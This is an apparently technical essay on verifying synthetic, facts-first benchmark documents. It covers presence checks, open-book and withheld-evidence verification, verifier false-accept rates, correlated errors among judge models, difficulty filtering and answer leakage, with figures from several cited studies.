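Facts-first pipelines often use presence checks, even if blind recovery is the more demanding test, partly because extracting facts from text is difficult. That difficulty is also a reason to start from facts. *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation* (Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues, 2023) studied a task in which a system reads a text and lists every fact in it as a subject, a relation and an object. The system may use only names from a fixed catalogue of 2.7 million people, places and things and 888 relations. The language models of the time could not do this because they lacked information about the catalogue, but they could write a passage that expressed a given set of facts from it.

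The result is a text paired with a list of its facts, which people would otherwise have to produce by hand. To test the pairs, Josifoski and colleagues had people list the facts expressed in 50 passages, then compared those lists with the ones already paired with the passages. They did the same for passages from REBEL, an earlier collection built by automatically matching existing text to catalogue facts.

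| Source of the passages | Listed facts that the text expresses | Facts in the text that are on the list |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL, existing text | 56% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5, code version | 70% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5, text version | 78% | 85% |

Writing text from facts gave much better pairs than matching facts to existing text, but even the better generator left out more than a fifth of the facts it was given. Current models should do better on such a simple task. Still, omissions like these are why a pipeline can't assume that a document contains its facts.

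The asymmetry makes blind recovery harder to use, because the verifier has to work in the more difficult direction. Kashyap and colleagues adopt the same argument as Josifoski and colleagues, and their results show how much the two directions can differ in difficulty. Qwen2.5 wrote reports from rows of tables, some covering company filings and others general knowledge, and Llama 3.3 checked them. Programs and the checking model found between 92% and 98% of the original numbers and dates in the reports. But when a model reconstructed the tables from the reports alone, it recovered only 11% of the values for the company filings and 14% for the other tables, so a pipeline that used this reconstruction as its filter would discard nearly everything.

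The reports could still have been readable. The model had to guess the table's columns before filling them in, and the scoring compared its values with the originals character by character. In one example, the table gives revenue as 2.65595E+11 and the report gives it as $265,595,000,000. The amounts are equal, but this scoring treats them as very different. A form with named fields, as in the outage example, removes the guessing, and a program can convert numbers to one format before comparing them.

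How much harder extraction is than writing therefore depends on the task. Josifoski and colleagues' catalogue was an extreme case, because a model could not have worked out which of the 888 relation names to use just by reading the text carefully. A current model should easily manage both writing and extraction for five plain facts in a hundred words. The gap matters more when there are many facts, when they are only implied, or when the text is long.

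### Missing facts and stray facts

Checking that each fact is present does not detect facts that should not be there. These stray facts matter a great deal in *Summary of a Haystack*, where the tested model summarises the "insights" on a subject and cites every document that contains them. Each collection has about 100 documents and 62 insights, which are specific facts such as one student's advice to use a certain meditation app for 15 minutes each morning. Each insight has to appear in at least five documents. If the benchmark's list of documents for an insight is wrong, a model that cites correctly loses marks, either for leaving out a listed document that lacks the insight or for citing an unlisted one that contains it.

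Half of the collections consist of news articles, and GPT-4o did all the work on these:

1. It removed duplicate subtopics and insights.
2. It sorted the remaining insights into subtopics. The pipeline dropped any insight that landed in a different subtopic from the one it was written for. This is a small round trip, carried out before any article exists.
3. It wrote an article from a random selection of insights.
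4. It checked the article for insights from the rest of the collection. If it found any, it rewrote the article without the sentences that contained them, up to five times.
5. It checked that the selected insights were all there. If any were missing, it rewrote the article to add them, again up to five times.

In the outage example, the second model would check for stray facts by looking in the report for the times of the shorter outage the week before. This is practical because it ignores harmless additions and looks only for those that the benchmark's questions might cover. But the check covers only the facts on its list, so it would miss a new end time that the generator had made up.

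After five rewrites, some mismatches between the articles and the lists remained. *Summary of a Haystack* reports that most of these were harmless paraphrases or partly missing details. Missing details can cause problems because the insights are meant to contain a number, a date or a name. If an article mentions the app but not the 15 minutes, it is unclear whether a model should cite it.

For the other half, which consists of conversations, GPT-3.5 wrote one chapter for each insight. GPT-4o then checked whether the chapter covered the right subtopic and insight, and if it didn't, GPT-3.5 tried again, up to ten times. Fewer than 1% of chapters needed five attempts. This is probably in large part because the task is easier, since each chapter has to convey only one fact, but a lenient verifier would produce the same figure. In this half the stronger model checks the weaker one, as the 2020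 paper on training questions recommends. It's hard to say which half has the better documents, because they also differ in subject and in how many facts the generator handles at once.

Kashyap and colleagues check for additions more strictly. Their checking model reads each report sentence by sentence, marks every claim as supported or unsupported by the table row, and scores the report from 1 to 5 for how well it avoids invention. The average score was 4.90 for company filings and 4.55 for the other tables. Such a check would flag an invented end time in the outage report. It would also flag the database restart at 02:50, the first complaint to the support desk and the meeting on Thursday, even though none of these changes an answer.

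Strict checks can even penalize additions that are true. One of the reports gives four dates from its table row and then mentions "fiscal year 2024", which follows from them. The date check counted this as a fifth date with no source and gave the report 80% for precision. Kashyap and colleagues also tried a filter that drops reports below 90% on this measure, which would have removed this one. The filter kept just over half of the company reports. A strict rule can work when the reports do little more than restate a table row in sentences. But when a benchmark encourages the generator to invent background, the verifier has to distinguish additions that change an answer from those that don't.

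### Answering the questions with all the documents open

One way to make that distinction is to have the verifier answer the benchmark's questions. Spencer combines this with an earlier presence check in *Ground Truth First*, the benchmark for assistants that remember a user's chats and emails over several weeks.

The presence check compares each chat session or email with the list of facts for its event. If a fact is missing, the generator, Amazon's Nova Pro, writes the text again. If the fact is still missing after several attempts, the document goes into the collection with a warning attached.

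It is better to keep a document that fails its check than to drop it, because the events form a timeline and a later message may refer to something the document introduced. The next stage can then remove any question that depends on the missing fact. In a benchmark of unrelated stories, such as MuSR, the pipeline can discard one story without affecting the rest.

In what Spencer calls an open-book test, a model reads everything written about a person and tries to answer each question, and the judge marks its answers. Of 220 questions, 215 (97.7%) passed, and Spencer removed the other five. The finished benchmark has 383 questions, so these figures cover only part of it.

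In all five failures, the documents contained the needed information, but the only evidence for the answer was something another person had written, such as an email from a relative, and the model declined to state it as fact. In the outage example, suppose no internal document gave the number of affected customers, but an outside supplier had emailed to say it was 312. A cautious model might reply that the supplier claims this but nobody has confirmed it. The judge would mark that reply wrong because the answer key has 312.

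The caution is useful elsewhere in Spencer's benchmark, which also contains emails with false claims, such as made-up demands for payment, to test whether an assistant will later repeat them as true. A model that treats every email as true would pass the open-book test but fail those questions. The benchmark rewards both remembering what other people have told the user and not trusting them too readily, and the five exclusions result from the conflict between the two.

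Removing the questions makes the answer key safer but the benchmark less balanced, because they were the ones an overly suspicious assistant would have got wrong. Without them, it loses fewer marks for ignoring legitimate information but still gains marks for ignoring the false claims. Spencer points out that a system can look secure partly by refusing to answer, and recommends reading the security results alongside results on honest messages from other people. An alternative would have been to keep the questions and accept answers that name the source, such as "according to your cousin, the venue has changed".

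The presence check did not cover details the generator added. The open-book test partly covers them, and it exposed one case of invented content. But a model can answer correctly even when a document contains unsupported details, or because the wording makes the answer easy to guess. Spencer leaves a full check for both missing and invented facts to future work.

The open-book test also depends on the collections being small. Each person's history was only a few thousand tokens long, so a current model can read all of it for every question. A model could not do this with the 500,000 documents of EnterpriseRAG-Bench. Even if a collection just fits in the verifier's context window, a wrong answer might mean only that the verifier overlooked something. If a benchmark is designed to be hard because it is long, the verifier needs some advantage over the tested model.

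### Withholding part of the evidence

The simplest way to help the verifier is to give it only the documents that contain the answer. It doesn't have to search, so a wrong answer is more likely to mean the item has a fault. But it won't see a document elsewhere in the collection that contradicts them. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this in *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* by showing verifiers several selections of the material, each of which tests one property of the item.

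Their benchmark has 429 questions about how well models search and weigh evidence. It is text-first, since GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and answers from real documents such as official reports. The collection for each question also contains real documents that a search returned but that do not help, and false distractors written by Claude Opus 4.6. The filter does not depend on where the documents came from, so a facts-first benchmark could use it unchanged. An item has to pass in all four of these views:

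| What the verifier sees | What the view tests | Reasons to reject |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the intended evidence | Whether the evidence is enough | The verifier gets another answer, needs outside information or finds several possible answers |
| The question only | Whether the answer is already known or guessable | The verifier confidently gives the right answer |
| The question and one supposedly irrelevant document | Whether the document really is irrelevant | The document supports the answer or supplies a step towards it |
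| The question and the distractors, without the intended evidence | Whether the distractors are tempting but possible to rule out | A distractor is obviously off the subject, or nothing in the question rules it out |

The verifier sees only the intended evidence and checks whether the question can be answered from it. It must also quote the passages that support its answer, which makes it harder to pass by guessing. In the outage example, it would have to cite both 02:14 and 04:05.

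In the view without documents, a correct answer counts against the question. The outage question would pass easily because the company is invented, but questions about real documents are much more likely to fail because the model may already know the answers. This view also detects questions whose wording gives away the answer.

Verifiers see the documents meant to be irrelevant one at a time, without the intended evidence. A verifier that also saw the intended evidence might dismiss another document as unimportant even though that document gave the answer too. This would be the same kind of error as a stray insight, because a model that relied on the second document would be right, but the document would be labeled irrelevant in the benchmark.

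The most unusual view contains only distractors. In one example from Yao and colleagues, the question is about a rule in the 2018 version of an international standard, and the distractor describes the 2006 version. The distractor covers the right subject and could mislead a careless reader, but a careful reader can rule it out because the question specifies 2018. Without the year, nobody could tell which document was right. The outage question needs its date for the same reason.

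In this view, the verifier also gets notes explaining how each distractor differs from the true evidence. This brings back the problem of leading questions, because a flaw is easier to see once someone has pointed it out. However, human annotators who worked without the notes judged the distractors valid in 96 of 100 accepted items, so the verifier does not seem to have accepted many items with invalid distractors because of the notes.

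Yao and colleagues use verifiers from several model families in these views. This matters most when the verifier sees only the question, because one model may have learned an answer that another doesn't know. When the verifiers have the intended evidence, using several guards against quirks in how one model reads it. But if every verifier has to answer correctly, one weak model is enough to reject a sound but difficult question.

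For each question, the tested model receives together an average of about three documents with the intended evidence, one or two irrelevant ones and four or five distractors. None of the four views includes this mixture. Two documents that are harmless separately can change the answer when a reader combines them. For example, a notice that the alert system's clock was running ten minutes fast would pass as irrelevant to the outage question because it doesn't mention an outage. But if the start time of 02:14 came from that system, the outage began at 02:04 and lasted 2 hours 1 minute.

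## What does a pass prove, and what does the filter throw away?

Even a good verifier passes some faulty documents and fails some faithful ones. How many faulty documents end up in the benchmark depends both on how often the verifier makes each mistake and on how often the generator gets a document right. A pass is therefore weaker evidence for facts that are hard to write up correctly than for easy ones.

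### How many accepted documents are faulty?

The calculation needs three probabilities:

- p, the chance that a draft is faithful
- s, the chance that a faithful draft passes
- f, the chance that a faulty draft passes.

Of all drafts, a share ps is faithful and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is faulty and passes. The faulty share of the accepted documents is therefore:

(1 − p)f / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the verifier passes 95% of faithful drafts (s = 0.95) and 20% of faulty ones (f = 0.2). The generator writes 2,000 drafts with easy facts, such as names and times, and 95% of these drafts are faithful. It also writes 2,000 drafts with hard facts, such as a motive the reader has to infer, and only 40% of these are faithful.

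| | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful drafts | 1,900 | 800 |
| Faulty drafts | 100 | 1,200 |
| Faithful drafts that pass | 1,805 | 760 |
| Faulty drafts that pass | 20 | 240 |
| Faulty share of accepted documents | 1.1% | 24% |

The verifier is equally accurate in both columns, but almost a quarter of the hard documents it accepts are faulty.

The effect of a pass is easier to see in odds, the number of faulty documents divided by the number of faithful ones. A pass multiplies these odds by f/s, which is about 0.21 here, however difficult the fact is. For easy facts, the odds fall from 0.05 to 0.01, but for hard facts they start at 1.5 and are still about 0.3 after the check.

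Eliminating false rejects would lower the faulty share of the hard documents only from 24% to 23%. Halving the false accepts would lower it to 14%, and a generator that got 70% of the hard drafts right instead of 40% would lower it to 8%. Improving the generator, for example by writing in chapters as MuSR does, can therefore improve the answer key as much as a stricter check. Applying the formula to a real benchmark would require measuring f by giving the verifier documents known to be faulty.

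If a model loses a mark for each fault, one that read perfectly would score only 76% on the hard documents, which make up 240 of the 260 faulty ones. The faults matter most when comparing strong models, because these models usually get the easy questions right and their ranking depends on the hard ones.

### Dropping failures or rewriting them

If the pipeline drops every draft that fails the verifier's check, 2,825 documents remain and 9.2% of them are faulty. Without the verifier, 32.5% would be faulty. But the filtering also leaves hard documents at 35% of the set instead of half, so the benchmark is easier than intended.

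The set loses hard documents mainly because the generator seldom writes them correctly. The verifier rejects few good ones. Of the 1,175 drafts it throws away, only 135 are faithful, and 95 of those are easy. Generating more hard drafts could restore the balance, but about 24% of the extra documents accepted would be faulty too.

Rewriting each document until it passes keeps the set half easy and half hard. Hard documents need two drafts on average. However, about 12.5% of the finished set is faulty, because hard documents are more often faulty and no longer drop out. Benchmark developers have to choose between a benchmark that is easier than planned and one that has the planned difficulty but more errors in its answer key.

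Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied the same procedure for models that solve problems. One model produces answers until a second accepts one. With enough attempts, the share of correct answers approaches the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. They call the difference between this precision and the first model's accuracy the verifier gain. In the example, the gain is about 4 points for easy facts and 36 for hard ones. They tested 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts per problem, and the verifier gain matched the measured improvement more closely as the number of attempts rose.

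The rule is exact only if all the items are equally hard. In the mixed example, precision is 90.8% when each document gets one draft, but when failed documents are rewritten until they all pass, 87.5% of the final set is faithful. A team that measured its verifier's precision on first drafts would therefore overestimate the share of faithful documents in its benchmark.

The generator may always get some facts wrong, for instance because it misapplies a rule. If the verifier passes 20% of faulty drafts, a document containing such an error has a 67% chance of getting in within five attempts and an 89% chance within ten. A limit on attempts, like the five rewrites in *Summary of a Haystack*, therefore protects quality as well as saving money. Rewriting is more useful when the pipeline gives the generator a description of what was wrong, because that can raise p instead of just giving the verifier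 another chance to pass a faulty draft.

### What verifiers tend to miss

Verifiers tend to miss the same kinds of fault repeatedly, though the calculation so far has treated false accepts as random. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) provides some examples. The benchmark tests whether a system can identify something from clues, look up its properties and do a calculation with them. It is facts-first, but a model writes questions rather than documents. A program takes data about a real mountain, company or chemical from public databases such as Wikidata and computes the answer. The model gpt-oss-120b then writes a question that describes the thing without naming it, and helps to check the question. People later reviewed 354 questions that had passed every automatic check and found 86 faulty.

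Some faults get through because the verifier fills gaps in a document with likely guesses. If the outage report left out the cause and mentioned only that Nair installed a new security certificate, a verifier might well enter "expired certificate" on its form, since that is the usual reason for replacing one, even though the company could have revoked the old certificate after a theft. Seven of the biochemistry questions in DRBENCHER have this type of fault. Wikidata records that a compound was found in an organism, but the question describes the organism as producing it. That is often true of such compounds, so a checker that makes the same assumption is unlikely to flag the error.

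Ambiguities pass the filter when the generator and the verifier read them the same way, as in the earlier example of a meeting "next Friday". Added facts pass because a presence check doesn't detect them. In one DRBENCHER question, the model described two unrelated capes as "twin headlands", though none of the facts it was given connected them.

The verifier may also miss a second valid answer, because it has little reason to keep looking once it has found one that matches the key. Lee and colleagues had a step for discarding ambiguous questions, but 24 of the 86 faulty ones still had a description that was unclear or fitted more than one thing. *REDSearcher* (2026), a method for generating search questions as training data, has an agent (a model that can use tools such as a search engine) attempt each question several times, and drops the question if the agent finds another answer that fits.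 *REDSearcher* describes this as a heuristic that cannot guarantee a unique answer.

The largest group of faults in DRBENCHER came from database entries that were wrong or out of date, which affected 30 of the 86 questions, most often in company accounts. Recomputing the answer could not detect these errors because the program reused the same entry. Benchmarks about fictional companies don't have this problem because nothing outside the benchmark can make their facts out of date.

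### Why a second verifier may add little

One remedy is to add a second verifier and accept only drafts that pass both. If each verifier passes 20% of faulty drafts and their errors are independent, 4% get past both, and the faulty share of the hard documents falls from 24% to 6%. The benefit is much smaller if both verifiers are biased toward concluding that certificates have expired.

The general formula is in the work of Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If two verifiers have false-accept rates f₁ and f₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors on faulty items, the share of faulty items that both accept is:

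f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁))√(f₂(1 − f₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared blind spots. Two verifiers with false-accept rates of 10% and 5% will both accept 0.5% of faulty items if their errors are independent. If the first verifier accepts every faulty item that the second accepts, the figure is 5%, ten times higher.

Here is the effect on the hard documents in the earlier example:

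| Verifiers | Faulty drafts accepted | Faulty share of accepted hard documents |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 24% |
| Two, correlation 0 | 4% | 6% |
| Two, correlation 0.25 | 8% | 12% |
| Two, correlation 0.39 | 10% | 15% |
| Two, correlation 1 | 20% | 24% |

(The three middle rows assume that false rejects are independent, so two verifiers together reject almost 10% of faithful drafts instead of 5%.)

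Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the written verdicts of pairs of models on false statements. They studied 15 open-weight models, whose internal values anyone can download. At this correlation, a second verifier still halves the faulty share, which is useful, but a verifier with independent errors would cut it to a quarter.

They also tested the common advice to choose a second model from another family (another developer's line of models). For this test, they read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. By one method, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but pairs from different families accepted the same false statement almost as often as pairs from the same family (8.9% against 9.8%). By another method, pairs from different families did so slightly more often. The rate varied far more between individual pairs, from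 0.5% to 29%. A second verifier's own error rate therefore seems to matter more than its family.

The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to a presence check. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that k correlated voters are worth, where φ is the average correlation between their errors:

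k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The majority vote of all nine was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%.

Agreement among all nine models was also weaker evidence than it looks. They chose the same label for 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though not always with the same label. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. Some of these sentences are open to interpretation, and "wrong" means only that a model disagreed with most of the annotators. But a verifier has to make many judgements of this kind, because documents often imply a fact without stating it.

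Larger panels don't remove the errors that every member makes. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. Chen had calculated a rate of 2.3% from the correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. Still, the result suggests that measuring how verifiers' errors overlap in pairs can make a large panel look safer than it is.

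Better models don't necessarily solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined cases where two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On another with 349 models, it was 42% compared with 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although the companies have announced no connection between them. A verifier from a different company may therefore still make the same mistakes as the model whose work it checks.

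Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers and corrected for agreement by chance. To show the effect on marking, they had Qwen2.5-72B judge written answers without a key. It accepted 71% of those from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

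A stronger verifier is still usually the better choice because it makes fewer errors in total. But the errors it does make are more likely to be ones that another strong model would also make.

The generator's errors matter as well as the second verifier's, and a verifier from a different family does seem to help catch them. Lu and colleagues had 37 models check their own answers, answers from their own family and answers from other families. Checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from other families. Better problem solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. This doesn't contradict Gorbett and colleagues, whose models judged fixed statements that none of them had written. The first verifier should therefore come from a different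 family from the generator, but there is less to gain from choosing a third family for the second verifier.

For names, times and amounts, a program is often a better second check than another model because it makes different mistakes. Exact matching cannot detect the swapped times in the outage report, but it would always catch a missing customer number, which a language model might overlook.

### Can a benchmark be harder than its verifier?

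A verifier that has to recover the facts or answer the question also limits how difficult the benchmark can be. It rejects even faithful documents if it can't understand them, so almost everything in the accepted set is within its ability. Scores on this set therefore can't show that a more capable model is better than the verifier.

The filter used by Yao and colleagues rejects a question if the verifier cannot answer it from the intended evidence. A rejected question might have a wrong answer key, or it might be sound but too hard for the verifier. They had people check 100 accepted items, and 94 were usable. They didn't check the rejected items, so, as they point out, their audit cannot measure false rejects. The documents did contain the answers to all five of Spencer's removed questions, which shows that false rejects happen.

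The hard documents that are accepted are also less trustworthy. The earlier example assumed the same verifier error rates for easy and hard facts, which is optimistic. Suppose the verifier usually misses the inference a document depends on, so it passes only 30% of faithful drafts instead of 95%. With p = 0.4 and f = 0.2 as before, half of the accepted documents are faulty. If s fell to 0.2, equal to f, a pass would provide no evidence that a draft is faithful, because faithful and faulty drafts would be equally likely to pass.

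The verifier can have an easier task than the tested model, which is the best reply to this objection. The verifier may read one short document, already given the fact to look for, while the tested model has to search a hundred documents and combine what it finds over several steps. In a facts-first benchmark, a program usually computes the answer, so the verifier doesn't have to solve the whole problem. Suppose a question needs ten facts from ten documents, and the verifier can recover each one 95% of the time. A tested model that reads equally well would get all ten only about 60% of the time, even if it made no search or reasoning errors.

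Results from Yao and colleagues support this reply. The tested models, unlike the verifiers, had to find the intended evidence among other documents. Even when that evidence came first, the best score among the nine models ranged from 68% to 93%, depending on the type of question. Faulty items could explain some of the lost marks, but not the effect of moving documents. On questions that need several steps, GPT-5-mini scored 80% when the intended evidence came first and 62% when it was in the middle. Both runs used the same questions, documents and answer key, so the lower score reflects a real difficulty that the verifiers did not face.

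However, a question that draws on more documents is more likely to have a wrong answer key. If 1.1% of documents are faulty, as for the easy facts above, and a fault in any document makes the key wrong, about 5% of questions that draw on five documents have a wrong key. If 9.2% are faulty, the figure is 38%. A check that is good enough for questions about single documents may therefore be far too weak for questions that need ten.

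The reply also works only when the difficulty comes from searching and combining. If the hard part is a subtle inference within one document, the verifier has to make that inference too. Telling the verifier the fact can help, but it also makes the verifier more lenient, so f rises along with s. For documents like these, people may need to check at least a sample. Finding out whether the limit makes model-written tests easier than human-written ones in practice requires comparing scores.

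### Dropping questions that a model can solve

Some authors filter in the opposite direction and remove questions that a model already gets right. In DRBENCHER, gpt-oss-120b tries each question ten times from memory, then ten more times with a web browser and other tools. If at least half of the attempts in either round succeed, the pipeline drops the question as too easy.

Filtering out the questions a model already answers correctly makes a benchmark harder, but it also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key. A model's answer almost never matches a wrong key, so the filter keeps these questions as if they were difficult. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key and the model can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. All 50 faulty questions remain, so their share rises from 5% to 21%.

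This may be partly why only 268 of the 354 DRBENCHER questions, or 76%, were valid. The share rises to 84% if stale data does not count as an error. The review covered only questions that had survived the filter, so it cannot show how many were faulty beforehand. The validity rate is also somewhat uncertain. Two annotators both judged 159 questions and agreed on 76% of them. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first author then reviewed every case and made the final decision. Most of the disagreements were about whether a clue overstated a fact or a description was ambiguous, which are also the hardest faults for a verifier to judge.

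Lee and colleagues recognised that using one model to both write and filter the questions could distort the benchmark. They ran the filter again on the same generated questions with Llama 4 Maverick, which they regard as the weaker model:

| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Kept by gpt-oss-120b | 113 |
| Kept by Llama 4 Maverick | 193 |
| Kept by both | 89 |

They conclude that the choice of filter model sets the difficulty but does not determine which questions or answers are valid. Their evidence is that the answer keys are identical for all 89 shared questions. But a program computed those answers before either filter ran, so they could not have differed. The match shows that the filter does not change the answer key, without showing that the key is correct.

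The choice of filtering model also seems to affect which questions are kept, not just how hard they are. If the two models differed only in strength, Llama, the weaker one, would have failed and kept all 113 questions that the stronger model kept. Instead, it solved 24 of them often enough to drop them. Some of this may be luck, since each decision rests on ten attempts. Even so, only 41% of the 217 questions kept by at least one model were kept by both, so the two filters produce quite different benchmarks.

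This could affect the ranking of tested models. Related models share errors, so a filter that keeps the questions one model gets wrong is likely to lower related models' scores more than others'. On the 268 valid questions, GPT-5.2, which comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, scored 11%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 18% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20%. The low score may have other causes, but the researchers could test this one by scoring the models on both filtered sets and checking whether the order changes.

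*REDSearcher* also removes questions that a model answers without tools, but it keeps a remaining question only if an agent with tools finds the expected answer in at least one of several attempts. This removes many questions with wrong answer keys, because an agent is unlikely to reach the same wrong answer by chance. The check is weaker when the agent shares the generator's mistake or has many attempts. An agent with a 5% chance of giving the wrong expected answer on each attempt will give it at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time. The check also limits difficulty again to what the agent can solve, although one success in several attempts is a much looser requirement than a reliable solution.

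In a human check of 500 *REDSearcher* questions, more than 85% passed, compared with 76% for DRBENCHER, or 84% without stale data. For DRBENCHER, Lee and colleagues asked whether the clues led to the right thing and whether the question was clear and free of errors, while the *REDSearcher* annotators, who had university-level education, judged whether a question was logically consistent and had enough evidence behind it. Because the results were close and the criteria differed, the comparison doesn't show that the lower limit produces more valid questions. Having people solve the questions would have been a stricter check, as it was for MuSR, but people with 30 minutes to search could solve only 47% of them.

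## How can a model find the answer without reading as intended?

A benchmark can have faithful documents and a correct answer key and still reward something other than reading. The answer may reach the tested model by an unintended route (leakage), or a surface pattern in the text may point to it (a shortcut). Most of the checks described so far would miss both problems, because they test whether a careful reader can get the answer, not whether a model can get it without careful reading.

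### Five routes for a leaked answer

The outage report can show each route and its remedy.

| Route | In the outage example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the fact or can guess it | The company is real and the outage was in the news, or expired certificates cause most of the benchmark's outages | Invent the people and events, and make the possible answers about equally common |
| The question contains the answer | "Which certificate fault stopped payments?" | Search each question for its answer, and put the question to a model without the documents |
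| The fact strays into another document | An email about overtime mentions an outage of 1 hour 51 minutes | Search the other documents for the fact, and test a model with the evidence removed |
| A file name or leftover prompt text reveals it | The file name is "expired_certificate_312_customers" | Use neutral file names, and search the documents for phrases from the prompt |
| The published benchmark enters training data | A model saw the question and its answer during training | Keep some questions private, or replace the set |

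### When the model already knows the answer

In *MemGym*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) concluded that a model can get most of its score from what it learned in training. One part of their benchmark imitates a research project. A model searches real scientific papers and Wikipedia articles over several turns, and has to combine facts from earlier turns to answer a question. In an early pilot, models with no memory of those turns still scored 0.70 to 0.85 out of 1.

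Their remedy was to make the material fictional. A language model lists the people, organisations, methods, numbers and years in each item and invents a substitute for each. A program then makes the same replacements in the question, the answer and all the documents, including the distractors. This keeps the replacements consistent, whereas a model rewriting each document separately might miss one.

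The average score without memory fell to 0.11, while models that had all the necessary notes scored 0.81. However, Xu and colleagues had also changed the verifier and the way the pipeline retried failed items, so the new names may not explain the whole drop. In the finished set, the average score without memory is higher, at about 0.27 over all questions, partly because the verifier accepts items on which a model without memory scores up to 0.5. The average is 0.33 on questions with three steps, 0.29 with four and 0.01 with five or six.

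Spencer cites the original figure as models answering 70 to 85% of the questions from prior knowledge, but it is an average mark from a judge that can give partial credit. Xu and colleagues also describe the limit of 0.5 as ensuring that no single document gives the answer. This suggests that the model without memory may still have seen a document in the pilot, in which case the pilot did not test prior knowledge alone.

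Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, did run such a control. (In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a system searches for documents before it answers.) They made two new versions of each of three public question sets. For one, GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and documents, using the originals only as examples. For the other, it replaced the names in the original questions and documents with invented ones. The table gives the range of scores for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash when they answered without any documents.

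| Question set | Original | Written from scratch | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 31–50% | 18–31% | 1–14% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 39–63% | 35–42% | 6–13% |
| QASC | 75–82% | 32–53% | 14–17% |

(QASC is multiple choice, so some of its remaining 14 to 17% is guessing.)

Asking a model for new material did not keep real facts out of the questions. The prompt told GPT-4o-mini to use entirely different facts and to write questions that nobody could answer without the documents, but one of its questions was about the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, a well-known film. Prior knowledge can also lead a model to a wrong answer when an invented name matches a real one. GPT-4o-mini made up a guitarist for a band called The Echoes, which is also the name of a real band. A tested model gave the real guitarist's name from memory and was marked wrong.

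Replacing the names lowered scores on HotpotQA even when the models were given the correct documents. GPT-5's score fell from 84% to 43%, and Claude's fell from 93% to 73%. The models may have been relying on memory even when they had the documents, in which case the lower scores measure their reading more accurately. Or the replacements may have damaged some questions, for example by changing a name that the reasoning depended on. Liu and colleagues check automatically that the altered questions keep the same structure of reasoning, but the surest way to tell would be to have people solve a sample of them.

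Leakage can also hide differences between systems. When GPT-5 answered the original HotpotQA questions using four different search methods, its scores fell between 84% and 87%. With the names replaced, they ranged from 30% to 47%. With only 74 questions, the exact gaps are uncertain, but it makes sense that the choice of search method matters more when the model can't answer from memory.

A facts-first benchmark about fictional people should do better, and *Ground Truth First* mostly does. In Spencer's control, a model with no record of the user's messages scored 15.2% on the short histories and 16.0 to 16.7% on the nine-week ones. Leaks may not explain all of these correct answers, because the right response to some questions is to decline, and a model that knows nothing about the user will often do so. The short histories also include 14 questions about false claims planted in emails. Spencer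 ran each three times, so they account for 42 of the 825 answers. A model that never saw the emails would probably pass all 42, which would be about a third of the 125 answers the control got right. A no-document control is therefore easiest to interpret when the paper reports its score separately for each type of question, next to the score expected from guessing or always declining.

### Screening the questions

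Authors can also use the control as a filter, as Yao and colleagues do, and drop any question that a model answers without the documents. *RAGRouter-Bench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a simpler screen. It is a text-first benchmark whose questions DeepSeek-V3 wrote about Wikipedia articles, fiction and legal documents. A program first checks whether the wording of the question contains the answer. A model then tries to answer without the documents, and any question it gets right is dropped.

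These screens and the checks for answerability left 3,414 of 7,444 questions. Among questions that need only one passage, 57% of those based on Wikipedia passed, compared with 91% for fiction and 93% for legal documents. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the overlap between Wikipedia and the model's training data. The pass rates combine all the checks, so they don't show how many questions each screen removed.

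Each screen misses some questions. Searching a question for its exact answer would not flag "Which certificate fault stopped payments?", because the word "expired" isn't in it, though a model could guess the answer. A closed-book test catches only the questions that the model taking it can answer, and a later model may know more. Liu and colleagues rejected every altered question that a model answered correctly in any of three attempts without documents, but the three stronger models they tested could still answer 1 to 17% of the remaining questions.

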